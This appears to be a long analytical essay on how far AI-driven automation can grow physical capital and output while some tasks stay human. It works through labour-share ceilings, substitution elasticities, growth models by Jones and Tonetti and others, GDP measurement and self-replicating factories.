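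The factor for workers is based on how much better the best people are than the average at similar jobs in the same industry. Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch combined 68 studies of actual output and 17 of work samples to measure how much workers' output varies. According to *AI’s most important number has never been measured*, the standard deviation was 19% of average output in simple jobs, 32% in moderately complex ones and 48% in complex professional and managerial work. If output follows a bell curve, someone who does better than 99% of colleagues produces about 1.4 times the average in simple jobs, 1.7 times in moderately complex ones and 2.1 times in the most complex.

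Most manual jobs belong to the first two groups, so a factor of two is somewhat high if AI only brings everyone up to the level of the best. Using 1.4 to 1.7 would lower the total from twelve to between eight and a half and ten, which is still close to the published estimate. Workers directed by AI could also outperform today's best, for instance because no one would wait for parts or instructions. And a few people may be many times better than average, which a bell curve would miss, though in factories the pace of the machines often prevents such large differences.

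The factor of three for organisations relies on ordinary firms catching up with the best ones. AI could plausibly copy good scheduling, stock control and training from one firm to another. But some leading firms do better because they have newer machines or already hired the best workers. AI's instructions can't supply newer machines, and the first factor already includes the gain from better workers. If better management alone were worth a factor of 1.5, the total would be six.

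The last factor requires the number of people moving from desk jobs to manual work to equal the number who do manual work now. That is a reasonable proportion for a rich country if AI takes over nearly all desk work, but some of those people will be too old or unfit for manual work, live too far away or refuse to do it. Those who do switch will also need tools, because under the growth rule used for the example economy, twice as many workers with the same stock of machines produce only about 1.7 times as much.

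Only the first two factors lower the human share. If each hour of work yields six times as much, the share falls to about 0.17. People who move from desk jobs add to the workforce but don't change how much labour a product needs. Until robots improve, these workers could do the repairs, wiring and installation that machines can't. Lee hopes people would refuse to spend their days obeying an earpiece, so the number willing to do it may depend on the pay and on how much control they keep over the work.

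## How far capital can grow while some work stays human

The most a fixed number of people can produce depends on the human share and on whether extra machines can make up for missing workers, and this limit is lowest when machines can't.

### The limit when nothing can replace people

Suppose 1,000 people make 1,000 robots a year, counting everyone from the mine to the assembly hall, so each robot takes one person-year of work. Machines then take over part of the work, and each robot takes only h person-years, where h is the human share. Under fixed proportions, the most the chain can produce is

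Y = L/h

where Y is yearly output and L is the number of people. If h is 0.05, the same 1,000 people can make 20,000 robots a year. Output can therefore grow 1/h-fold before the chain runs out of workers. That is 4.3 doublings for a share of 0.05 and 6.6 for a share of 0.01. Halving the human share always adds exactly one doubling, whatever the share was before.

Until the chain reaches this ceiling, it has workers to spare, so each new machine adds as much output as the last and output grows in proportion to capital. Growth stops abruptly at the ceiling because another machine would stand idle. The last column of the table shows how soon the earlier example economy, which reinvests 80% of its output and grows by about 22% a year, reaches the ceiling.

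| Human share | Possible growth in output | Doublings | Years until the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.7-fold | 0.7 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 5-fold | 2.3 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 20-fold | 4.3 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 100-fold | 6.6 | 21 |

People could not tell from output figures that growth was about to stop. With a human share of 0.05, the economy would grow as fast in year 13 as in year one, and growth would stop a year later. The number of people still free to take on work would be a better guide. The table also shows that when growth is fast, further automation prolongs it only briefly. Cutting the share from 0.05 to 0.01 removes four-fifths of the remaining human work but extends the boom by only about seven years.

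### One task in 20

Binder uses this arithmetic to argue that a few tasks that resist automation would change the path of growth less than people tend to think. In a chain with 20 tasks and 50 people on each, imagine that machines learn to do 19 of the tasks. The 50 people on the last task are already busy, so on their own they can't support any growth. But the other 950 are now free, and if they all switch to the last task, it has 20 times as many workers and the chain can produce 20 times as much. Binder expects that by then engineers will probably have automated that task too.

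Binder makes the same point about construction. If automation cut the labour needed for a given amount of building to a tenth, the present construction workforce could build ten times as much.

Leaving one task in 20 to people gives a human share of 0.05 only if every task takes the same amount of work. If the last task had occupied 200 of the 1,000 people, output could grow only fivefold. Human work also counts toward h only if production needs it. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which is not. Hours spent showing visitors around a robot factory, for example, don't belong in h.

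The argument depends heavily on displaced workers moving to the remaining tasks. If a fraction m of them do so, the growth that the chain can support is

[h + m(1 − h)]/h

When the human share h is 0.05, output can't grow if none of the displaced workers move. It can grow 2.9-fold if a tenth of them move, 10.5-fold if half do, and 20-fold only if all do. With h at 0.01, output could grow 10.9-fold if a tenth moved, so getting five times as many workers to move raises output about as much as cutting the human share to a fifth of its size.

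Workers can also come from outside the chain, which multiplies the ceiling. If as many people join as the chain employed at the start, a 20-fold ceiling becomes 40-fold, as it would if the human share halved. Forethought assumes that people leaving desk jobs could double the number of manual workers, which would have this effect. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence saturation and the future of work* describes a model of such a shift, in which AI gets cheaper much faster than physical machines do, so it takes over thinking tasks first and pushes people towards physical work.

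Suppose a machine-making chain starts with a tenth of a country's workers. Even if everyone else joined, its staff could grow only tenfold, raising the ceiling from 20-fold to 200-fold. The real gain would be much smaller, since people would still want nurses and teachers. Once the chain has hired everyone willing to join, the ceiling can rise further only if the population grows, people work longer hours or the human share falls.

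### When extra machines can make up for missing people

Fixed proportions are often too strict an assumption, even for jobs no machine can do. A factory short of mechanics can scrap a faulty machine instead of repairing it, and one short of inspectors can install more sensors or check only one product in ten.

The elasticity of substitution measures how far machinery can replace human work. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) recounts that Robert Solow's original growth model assumed an elasticity of 1, and that economists later adopted a more flexible rule that allows other values. In this rule, h is the fraction of tasks that people do, because the hours of work in each product now also depend on the amount of machinery.

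An elasticity of 0.5 gives a simple formula. Spread K units of machinery evenly over the machines' tasks and L people evenly over the human tasks. Each machine task then gets K/(1 − h) units, and each human task gets L/h people. Under fixed proportions, output would equal the smaller of these two numbers. With an elasticity of 0.5 it equals their harmonic mean, the kind of average that gives a car's overall speed when it drives part of the distance fast and part of it slowly:

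Y = 1/[(1 − h)²/K + h²/L]

Nayebi (2025) uses a more general version of this formula in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* to study how governments could share the gains from AI. The term h²/L stays the same however large K becomes, so output can never exceed L/h². For a human share of 0.05, that limit is 400 times L, which is the amount the same people could produce without machines.

The factor of 400 is 20 times 20. The first 20 comes from moving all workers into the last twentieth of the tasks, as under fixed proportions. The second comes from using only a twentieth as much of the human tasks in each product. That seems possible for repairs, since owners can replace machines more often instead of repairing them. It is harder to imagine for connecting a cable, which somebody has to do once in every new building.

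The next table compares four elasticities, all with a human share of 0.05. One unit of machinery can replace one worker on an automated task, and each case starts with 19 units per person. Output is in multiples of what people could make alone.

| Capital | Elasticity 0 | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 units per person | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Twice as much | 20 | 37 | 38 | 39 |
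| 20 times as much | 20 | 72 | 205 | 344 |
| Unlimited | 20 | 72 | 400 | No ceiling |

All four start from the same output because at that point every task gets the same amount of work. With less machinery than this, some people still work on tasks that machines could do. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) derives this condition for this kind of model. Each new machine then frees one of those people for the human tasks, and output keeps growing in step with machinery. So if people can move freely between tasks, the elasticity affects growth only after the first 20-fold increase.

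For any elasticity σ below 1, the ceiling is L × (1/h)^(1/(1 − σ)). *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) also finds that output then stays bounded, however much capital accumulates. The height of the ceiling depends heavily on σ. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022) collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, which would put the ceiling at about ten trillion times L, too high ever to matter. After they corrected for two problems of method and for publication bias, the tendency of some results to reach print more easily than others, the average fell to 0.3, which would put the ceiling at 72 times L.

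The true value for the last few tasks could be lower still, because past estimates cover all kinds of work, including much that machines replace easily, while automation leaves people with the work that machines replace worst. Epoch AI estimated that automating all remote work would at least double the size of the economy and might multiply it more than tenfold, depending on how easily remote work can replace other work. *Comment on Barnett 2025* raises a similar objection to that estimate, that the evidence comes from much smaller shifts, partly during the pandemic, when the tasks that went remote were the ones best suited to it. But engineers who have decades to redesign products can save far more human work than a factory manager can this year. A ceiling of 20 is therefore cautious for a share of 0.05, and something like 72 is plausible if industry has time to adapt.

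Because capital wears out, growth stops before output reaches the ceiling. Suppose capital at the table's starting point is worth three years of output, as in the earlier example economy, and 5% of it wears out each year. With an elasticity of 0.5, output would settle at about 115 times L if the economy invested 20% of it, and at about 330 times L if it invested 80%.

### How long the speed-up lasts without a ceiling

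With an elasticity of 1, output is proportional to K^(1−h) × L^h. Output rises without limit as capital grows, but output per unit of capital falls. If capital grows 20-fold, output per unit of capital falls to 20^(−h) of its starting value, which is 17% for a human share h of 0.6 and 86% for a share of 0.05.

Growth still slows down in the end, and it is possible to work out how fast. Let z be the amount of capital per unit of yearly output, K/Y. The workforce grows at rate n, each worker's efficiency at rate g, and capital wears out at rate δ, while s is the share of output invested. The growth equation for capital then becomes

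dz/dt = h[s − (δ + n + g)z]

The ratio z stops rising when it reaches s/(δ + n + g), which is approximately the long-run ratio in Nayebi's model too. From then on, capital grows only as fast as the workforce and its efficiency. The gap between z and this final value closes at the rate h(δ + n + g), so it halves every

0.69/[h(δ + n + g)] years

If δ, n and g add up to 8% a year, the gap halves every 14 years with a human share of 0.6 and every 173 years with a share of 0.05. The human share appears in the formula because people are the input that doesn't accumulate. The less production depends on them, the longer capital can grow before their scarcity matters.

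Suppose two economies each invest 20% of their output and have settled at a capital stock worth 2.5 years of output. Each loses 5% of its capital a year to wear, and n and g add up to 3%. Both then raise investment to 80% of output.

| Years later | Growth of capital, h = 0.6 | Growth of capital, h = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% a year | 27% a year |
| 10 | 10% | 24% |
| 20 | 6% | 21% |
| 50 | 4% | 16% |

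After 20 years the more automated economy has about 116 times its original capital, and the less automated one has about ten times. After 50 years the formula gives the more automated economy over 20,000 times, but land, energy or raw materials would almost certainly have slowed its growth by then. So with an elasticity of 1, a human share of 0.05 hardly limits capital growth over any period worth planning for.

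Better methods also raise growth more when the human share, h, is small. Suppose they let the same machines and people make 1% more each year. Some of the extra output becomes new capital, which raises output again. With an elasticity of 1, total growth settles at 1% divided by h, which is 1.7% a year for a share of 0.6 and 20% for a share of 0.05. Trammell and Korinek derive this multiplier for an economy where land is the scarce input and point out that the same logic applies to scarce skills.

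This would be an exception to the rule that a fixed human share eventually ends fast growth. It requires the elasticity to stay at 1 or above even when each person works with thousands of times more machinery than today, and the corrected estimate of 0.3 makes that doubtful.

### A ceiling that rises

So far we have held the human share h constant while output grew. If engineers keep automating, h falls and the ceiling L/h rises. The ceiling's growth rate equals the workforce's growth rate plus the rate at which h shrinks. Under fixed proportions, once a chain with a fixed workforce has reached the ceiling, each further doubling of output requires the human share to halve.

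Capital could still grow fast by ordinary standards. South Korea's physical capital grew by about 13.2% a year at the peak of its economic boom, according to *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, a forum post by an engineer. To match that, the human share would have to halve about every five and a half years. Halving once a decade would allow growth of about 7% a year. To keep up the yearly doubling that Binder estimates for a fully automated economy, the share would have to halve every year, falling from 0.05, for example, to below 0.001 in six years.

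When extra machines can partly replace people, output can grow faster than the human share falls. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output has a ceiling of L/h², where L is human labor and h is the human share, so halving the share quadruples the ceiling.

Each halving of h is likely to be harder than the last, because engineers will tend to automate the easier tasks first. At the ceiling, though, each halving still frees half of all workers, because the entire workforce is doing the remaining tasks. In the 1,000-person chain, that is 500 people whether h falls from 0.05 to 0.025 or from 0.01 to 0.005. A shortage of workers would also push up their pay. Trammell and Korinek show that if machines can do a job at some cost, however high, rising wages will eventually make the machines worth building.

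Whether someone automates the last tasks in time, as Binder expects, depends on how soon growth reaches the ceiling. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* projects that American energy production will reach eight times its present level 7.7 years after full automation. If growth continued at the rate the model reaches by then, production would reach 20 times its present level about nine and a half years after full automation, or about six if all equipment ran day and night. An economy that still needed people for some tasks would probably grow no faster than this, so engineers would have at least six years, and more likely a decade, to automate the last twentieth of the work.

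That may not be enough for every task. FANUC has worked on automating its own factories for over forty years and still finds some inspection hard to automate. But it did most of that work with robots that could neither see well nor plan, and AI at the level Binder assumes would help most with tasks that need those abilities. Fast progress looks less likely for work done by feel, which also needs better hardware. Even if engineers had managed only one halving by the time the economy reached 20-fold growth, though, the economy would still have room to double again.

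### Skills, places and pay

The ceiling assumes that displaced workers are as good at the remaining tasks as the people already doing them. *Skilled and Unskilled Labor Are Less Substitutable than Commonly Thought* (Havranek, Irsova and colleagues, 2021) gives a reason to doubt this. If the last task needs a qualified electrician and only 50 of 1,000 workers are electricians, freeing the other 950, who are warehouse workers and drivers, does nothing for growth until some of them have trained.

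Training can turn this from a fixed limit into a delay. Suppose each electrician can teach two apprentices at a time and an apprenticeship takes four years. The number of electricians then triples every four years and grows 20-fold in about 11 years, if enough people have the ability and want to learn. That is only slightly faster than the example economy would need. AI that talks people through unfamiliar jobs could greatly shorten the training, but less so for work where a mistake can kill someone.

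Workers displaced by AI also need time to find new jobs. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models them as searching for work in other occupations, with some unemployed in the meantime. A six-month search would hardly affect growth that takes 14 years to reach its ceiling. The effect would be much larger if many displaced workers gave up searching and retired.

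Distance can lower the ceiling too. Suppose the 1,000 workers live in ten towns of 100 each, and all the work that still needs people is in one town and takes 50 workers at first. If nobody moves, that town's 100 workers can only double output. This is less of a problem for factories, since companies can build new ones where the free workers live. But mines and ports have to be where the ore and the deep water are, so their workers must travel or the companies must find ways to need fewer of them.

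When workers become scarce, higher wages attract people to the remaining jobs, but they also tend to reduce saving by shifting income to workers. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly on wages save less than those who live mainly on income from capital. Suppose owners save 80% of their income and workers save 10%. If wages rise from 10% of all income to 60%, total saving falls from 73% of income to 38%. If capital is worth three years of output and 5% of it wears out each year, its growth rate would fall from about 19% a year to 8%, even if output per unit of capital had not yet fallen.

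People might also decide to work less as they grow richer. If everyone halved their hours, the ceiling would halve too. This would reduce growth but wouldn't necessarily make people worse off.

### Work that grows faster than output

The 1/h ceiling also depends on each new robot taking as much human work as the last. If the human work per robot rose by 10% with every doubling of output, a starting human share of 0.05 would allow about 14-fold growth instead of 20-fold. If that work fell by 10% with every doubling, because larger plants use workers more efficiently, the limit would be about 34-fold.

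The work needed for mining could increase. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, Binder estimates that over the first several doublings, mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc would take two to three times as much capital per tonne, and iron closer to one and a half times, because miners would have to turn to poorer deposits. If the human work also tripled, the effect on the whole chain would be modest. In the earlier example of a robot that embodies 60 units of labour, mining and materials account for 8. If they made up the same fraction of the remaining human work, tripling the work they need would lower the ceiling from 20-fold to about 16-fold. This estimate is too pessimistic, because smelting doesn't get harder in the same way and manufacturers can switch to cheaper metals.

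Coordination could be a worse problem. If every factory had to make arrangements with every other, 20 times as many factories would mean about 400 times as many pairs. If half of the remaining human work grew in proportion to the number of pairs, a human share of 0.05 would limit growth in output to less than sixfold. Companies avoid most of this work by dealing with a few suppliers each and relying on prices and standard parts to coordinate the rest, and AI could handle much of the paperwork.

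However, people may want to keep some of these decisions for themselves. A commenter replying to the engineer's forum post argues that even with fully automated production, people would probably still want to judge whether the products are useful and decide what to make next, and that this could be more work than many assume. How much this work limits growth depends on what people are deciding. Choosing a robot design takes about the same time whether the factory makes 1,000 robots or a million, but the total time needed to approve each new mine or power station grows with the number built.

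Some limits don't involve hours of work. *Weak point in most important century full automation* raises the worry that AI could do 99% of research and still be held up by the last 1%, for example if it could design and run experiments but not get regulatory clearance for them. If clearance is slow because the agency has too few staff, the 1/h arithmetic applies, and a hundred times as many officials could deal with a hundred times as many applications. But more staff can't shorten a year of public consultation required by law, and that wait delays each round of new factories however small the human share becomes.

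## What economists' growth models say about tasks that resist automation

Machines have been taking over human tasks for more than 150 years, yet American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870. A desk computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), but growth did not speed up. Growth economists have therefore spent much of their effort explaining why automation hasn't caused explosive growth. Many think the tasks left to people matter more as machines take over the rest.

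### Why spending moves to the work people still do

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, begins with an older model by the economist Joseph Zeira, in which people do each task until someone automates it and machines do it from then on. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, long-run growth equals the yearly improvement in methods divided by the human share of tasks, as in the multiplier described earlier. Growth and capital's share of income should therefore both rise as automation spreads.

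Aghion and his co-authors think this fits the past badly. Automation continued through most of the twentieth century, but both stayed fairly stable.

They get a better fit with an elasticity below 1, which means that plenty of one task can't make up for a lack of another. The table uses the earlier formula with an elasticity of 0.5 and gives output in multiples of what each person could make without machines.

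| Tasks automated | Machinery per person | Output per person | Spending on human tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 18 | 10.7 | 67% |
| 75% | 720 | 15.8 | 99% |
| 95% | 720 | 266 | 67% |

Between the first row and the second, the amount of machinery grows 40-fold but no new tasks are automated, and output rises by less than half. The automated tasks become so cheap that almost all spending goes to the tasks people do. Economists call this cost disease, after William Baumol's observation in 1967 that industries with fast-rising productivity often shrink as a share of the economy, while slower ones, such as many services, take a larger share of spending. In the third row, machines have also taken over four-fifths of the tasks people still did. Output is 25 times as high as in the first row, and human tasks fall back to two-thirds of spending.

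Two forces therefore pull against each other. Automating more tasks raises the share of spending that goes to machines, and adding machines to tasks already automated lowers it. Growth can be steady if the forces balance. Suppose engineers automate a constant fraction θ of the remaining human tasks each year. The ceiling on output was L × (1/h)^(1/(1 − σ)), so if h shrinks at rate θ, the ceiling rises at

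θ/(1 − σ)

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year produces 2% annual growth. In an example by Aghion and colleagues, the share of tasks done by people falls toward zero, but people still earn about two-thirds of all income.

Growth accelerates if θ rises over time or if machines eventually take over every task. Aghion and colleagues say economists don't know enough about what drives automation to predict which path automation will take.

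### How fast the human share of tasks has fallen

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure θ by combining official American data on output, machinery and hours with estimates of how many tasks machines did in each decade. For the estimates, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 to 150 essential tasks for each industry and judge whether machines did each one. By this count, people did 67% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 19% in 2023. The human share fell by about 1.7% a year, halving roughly every 40 years. In computers and electronics, it fell by 4.2% a year, halving about every 16 years.

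Both rates are too slow to allow the fast growth discussed earlier. Under fixed proportions, even growth of 7% a year requires the human share to halve every decade. But private business includes shops and care homes, which a chain of machines could do without, and counting tasks does not measure the hours people spend on them.

According to Jones and Tonetti, automation raises productivity mainly after a firm switches to a machine, because machines improve faster than people do. The switch itself saves almost nothing, since a firm makes it when the machine becomes as cheap as a worker. In private business, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. At that rate, a robot that costs the same as a worker today would cost about half as much as the worker in 20 years.

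They also estimated what would have happened if machines had kept improving but nobody had automated any more tasks after 1950. At least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra machines and hours don't explain, would not have happened. This supports the idea that better machines alone aren't enough and the human share has to keep falling.

The direction of the finding seems more reliable than its size. The numbers depend heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If the true rate of automation were half the estimate, the method's lower limit on the machines' advantage would be only 0.1 points a year instead of 3.6. The January 2026 version of the paper called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in its results. That version also assumed an elasticity of 0.5 instead of 0.3, and put the lost productivity growth at 134%, more than all the growth that occurred.

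### Simulated growth to 2060 and beyond

To show how strongly weak links can hold back output, Jones and Tonetti imagine that machines become infinitely good at some tasks while everything else stays the same. Output is then multiplied by

[1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1 − σ))

where s is the share of income that those tasks account for now. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so with an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2%. Thinking work accounts for roughly a third of income. Unlimited amounts of it would raise output by 19% with an elasticity of 0.3 and by 50% with 0.5.

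This calculation leaves out the people who used to do the thinking. If they moved to the remaining jobs and doubled the workforce there, the gain would be 48% instead of 19%, or 100% instead of 50%. The gain would increase further once owners built more machinery for them.

The full simulations add research, with part of output funding new ideas that improve machines. The improved machines then take over more tasks, including some in research. Jones and Tonetti run the model once with machines improving at the rate seen in private business since 1950, and once with all machines improving as fast as in the computer industry.

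In the run based on private business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the run based on computers, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes then approach infinity before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. In a May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gave a faster version in which growth reaches 13% a year.

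For each run, they consider three long-term possibilities: machines eventually do everything, the human fraction shrinks forever without reaching zero, or 3% of tasks stay human permanently. In the third case, growth eventually falls to the slow rate at which people improve. But in the private business run, the three paths are almost identical for the next 75 years. Binder's argument about one task in 20 similarly implies that a small permanent human share would matter little until growth came close to the limit set by that share.

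Whether growth explodes in the middle case depends on the strength of the feedback between output and ideas, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ (phi). A simple version is

dX/dt = gX^Φ

where X is output, starting at 1, and g is its initial growth rate. If Φ is 1, growth stays constant. If Φ is above 1, growth speeds up as output rises, and output becomes infinite after 1/[(Φ − 1)g] years. In January, Jones and Tonetti estimated Φ at 1.40 for private business. With initial growth of 1.4%, the explosion would take 178 years. In March, with the lower elasticity, their estimate was 0.95, so there was no explosion at all, though growth would very slowly climb toward 19% a year. The computer run has a Φ of 2.06. A modest change in one uncertain number was therefore enough to change the prediction for the distant future, but it hardly affected the next few decades.

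The assumed investment rate matters more for physical capital. Both runs fix it at 20% of output, whereas in the earlier example, raising it to 80% made capital grow by 27% a year at first. The simulations therefore don't test what would happen if automation made it worthwhile to reinvest most of the economy's output.

### Which tasks growth needs

Jones and Tonetti treat every task as essential, while Restrepo separates bottleneck work from supplementary work. Bara (2025) restates this distinction precisely in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*. A task is a bottleneck if, whenever output grows without limit, either people and machines do more and more of it or the value of doing a little more of it rises without limit. Repairing pumps is a bottleneck if every chemical plant needs working pumps. Performing plays is supplementary if output can grow forever while the number of plays stays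 the same and the value of one more play stays limited.

Restrepo assumes that AI can do any valuable work given enough computing power. The economy then automates all bottleneck work, but may leave some supplementary work to people forever, because computing power is worth more elsewhere. Fortune (2026) quotes Restrepo's example of work that would get the computing power first, which is reducing existential risks. People would still add to output, but their numbers would no longer limit it. Pay would settle at the cost of the computing power that could do the same job. If a machine could do an hour of a person's work for $5, an employer would have no reason to pay the person more than that. Wages would shrink toward zero as a share of income, even if many people still had jobs. People could therefore keep doing a lot of work without slowing the growth of physical capital.

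Bara objects that some bottlenecks are physical. Moravec's paradox is that tasks people find easy, such as walking or handling objects, tend to be hard for machines, even though some difficult mathematics is easy for them. In Bara's example, an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as an hour of thinking, and computing power grows by 22% a year. Machines can take over all the thinking after about 11.5 years and all the physical work after 92.

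The 92-year estimate assumes slow growth in computing power. If computing power doubled every year, the same gap would close in about 27 years. More computing power would not be enough, though, because robots also need durable hands that can do the work. Bara's formula implies that output would grow by about 10% a year while the gap closed, because it assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between thinking and physical work. If the two were needed in fixed proportions and the number of people doing physical work stayed the same, growth would soon stop.

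Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) makes a related criticism of Jones and Tonetti, whose examples of tasks that may stay human for decades are calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sports. A chain that makes machines can expand without most of these. Rewiring is the clear exception, since factories need electricians too. Somebody may also have to negotiate for land and supplies.

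Bayesian Investor expects machines to do the necessary tasks better than people by about 2030, and the economy to grow at least 30% a year by 2040. The 2030 date looks optimistic for repairs, since the best language models finished only about one in ten of the hardest robot tasks in late 2026. But robots have improved quickly enough in recent months that a continuation of the 1950–2023 pattern looks too slow.

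### Automation, machine building and data

Once a task can be automated, the machines to do it still have to be built. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, describe a race between automation and capital accumulation. In their model, work consists of small tasks that differ in complexity, and technology gradually makes more complex ones automatable. If task complexity has no upper limit and enough tasks are very complex, people always have enough to do and wages may rise forever. If there is a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall before then if automation outpaces machine building so much that there are too many workers for the remaining tasks.

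If machines can do 19 of the tasks in the 20-task chain, but the owners have enough machines for only ten, many people still do jobs that machines could do and have to compete with them on price. Workers are plentiful, so the chain can grow as fast as it can build machines. Once it has enough machines for all 19 tasks, people are scarce again and their pay rises. Falling pay in mines and factories during rapid automation would therefore suggest that a shortage of machines is limiting growth, while sharply rising pay would suggest a shortage of people.

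In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Korinek explains that he and Suh compared gradual automation with AI that becomes able to transform the economy within 5 or 20 years. The faster the change, the more likely machine building is to fall behind it.

In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model machines that learn tasks from data. Doing a task produces data, which makes machines better at that task and similar ones, and better machines take over more tasks. If the stock of capital stays fixed, this loop can automate nearly everything, but the last tasks take very long. The human fraction falls as a power of time. For example, if it were inversely proportional to time and stood at 10% in year 10, it would reach 5% in year 20 and 2.5% in year 40. Each halving would take twice as long as the one before, so a ceiling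 set by human work would rise more and more slowly.

Farboodi and colleagues find that if capital can accumulate alongside data, output grows without limit within a finite time. This holds even when tasks are poor substitutes for one another, extra data helps less and less, and machines wear out quickly. Data improves machines at the tasks they already do, lets them take on new tasks, and never wears out. Building more machines produces more output and more data, so machines and data reinforce each other.

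The assumption that doing a task produces usable data is weak for physical work because, as Brooks points out, nobody has a good way to record touch. Farboodi and colleagues allow for something like this in their model, where a core of data-rich industries automates quickly and a periphery has to wait for useful data to reach it. Repair and construction could remain in the periphery until more robots do such work and record it themselves.

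Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu made an earlier case for runaway growth in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a 2023 review of the arguments. If AI can replace people broadly, the economy can make more workers as well as more machines. Doubling both should double output, and it also doubles research effort, so output more than doubles. If output rose 2.2-fold each time, capital would be growing about twice as fast after seven doublings, assuming the same share of output is reinvested and there is little wear. Erdil and Besiroglu found growth about ten times as fast as today's plausible but thought high confidence unjustified, partly because of regulation and physical bottlenecks. Their argument needs AI and robots that can replace nearly all workers, so it doesn't show how much growth is possible while people still do a few essential tasks.

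### GDP and the number of machines

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement over growth to how seriously economists take weak links. Another part comes from what each side measures. Jones and Tonetti predict gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces, including nursing and haircuts. Binder is mainly concerned with physical output and replies that rising prices for human services don't stop that output from growing.

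GDP growth is roughly the average of the growth rates of its parts, weighted by their shares of spending. If the output of goods grows by 20% a year and services don't grow, GDP grows by 8% a year when goods make up 40% of spending, but by only 1% when cost disease has reduced their share to 5%.

The difference can become very large over many years. Suppose fully automated factories make 100 times as many goods as before, while people provide the same services. Goods start at 40% of spending, and the elasticity of substitution between goods and services is 0.5.

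| Measure | Growth |
|---|---|
| Physical output of goods | 100-fold |
| GDP at the original prices | 41-fold |
| GDP with prices updated continuously | 1.7-fold |

All three numbers describe the same economy. American statisticians update the prices they use every year, so official GDP would come closest to the last one. The 1.7 figure may be the best measure of how well off people are, because a hundredfold increase in goods does little for a patient who needs a nurse, but it is badly misleading as a measure of how many machines there are.

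Jones and Tonetti point out that computers' share of American income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even as computing power grew enormously, and treat this as evidence of weak links. Computing is also an example of how the output of one product can soar while GDP rises by 2% a year. But much of the growth in computing power came from packing more transistors onto each chip, which took far less extra labour and material than making more excavators or steelworks would.

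Binder's reply is convincing for services that the production chain doesn't use. For example, a shortage of kindergarten teachers doesn't stop a steelworks. But services and factories compete for the same workers, so cost disease can slow physical output too.

Suppose 40% of workers make goods, 60% provide services, and automation then cuts the labor needed to make each good to a twentieth. If services kept their 60% of workers, the economy could make 20 times as many goods. But if the elasticity of substitution between goods and services is 0.5, households would want only about four and a half times as many goods for each unit of services, even at a twentieth of the old relative price. Most of the displaced workers would therefore move into services. Ignoring the cost of machinery, services would rise by 45% and goods output about 6.5-fold, which is about two-thirds less than the possible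 20-fold because human services are scarce.

That result assumes that households decide what the economy makes. Companies that want more computing power, or governments that want more weapons, could keep buying machines long after households had enough goods, and could use those machines to build more. Physical capital could then grow much faster than consumption or GDP, as long as somebody was willing to pay for it.

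## When a chain of machines can reproduce and finance itself

A chain that builds far more machines than are needed to meet household demand must have a steady buyer for them, unless income from existing machines can pay for new ones. The chain also needs a source for all its parts and must build new machines faster than the old ones wear out. It may meet some of these conditions but not others.

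### Making every part

In 1980 NASA held a summer study on a factory that would copy itself on the Moon. The design in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) starts with a "seed" of 100 tonnes. Its robots would dig lunar soil, extract metals and other materials, shape them into parts and assemble the parts under a roof of solar cells. The seed would make 100 tonnes of its own components each working year, enough for one copy.

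The closure of a manufacturing system is the fraction of its own parts and materials that it can make. A factory has full closure if it can make every piece that one would find by taking it apart, in sufficient quantity and fast enough.

Adding a machine to make a missing part tends to create a need for other new parts. A factory that can't make ball bearings needs a grinding machine, and then it also has to make the grinding machine's parts. The list of parts stops growing only if each part requires, on average, less than one new kind of part. If a factory starts with 1,000 kinds of part and each kind on the list requires an average of 0.5 new ones, the list ends at 2,000. With an average of 0.9, it ends at 10,000.

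The world economy already has full closure, with people doing much of the work. Nobody knew in 1980 how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be, and the lunar study doesn't settle the question. Earlier studies of manufacturing in space, which did not require the factory to copy itself, concluded that 90% to 96% closure was possible. The remaining 4% to 10% would come from Earth as "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make.

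A fixed supply of vitamin parts limits how much the factory can produce. If V is the yearly supply in tonnes and c is closure, the most it can make is

Y = V/(1 − c)

tonnes of machines a year, which has the same form as the labour ceiling L/h. With 10 tonnes of parts a year and 96% closure, the limit is 250 tonnes. At 90% closure it is 100 tonnes. If 5% of the machines wear out each year, a factory limited to 250 tonnes stops growing once it has 5,000 tonnes of machines, because all new output then goes into replacements.

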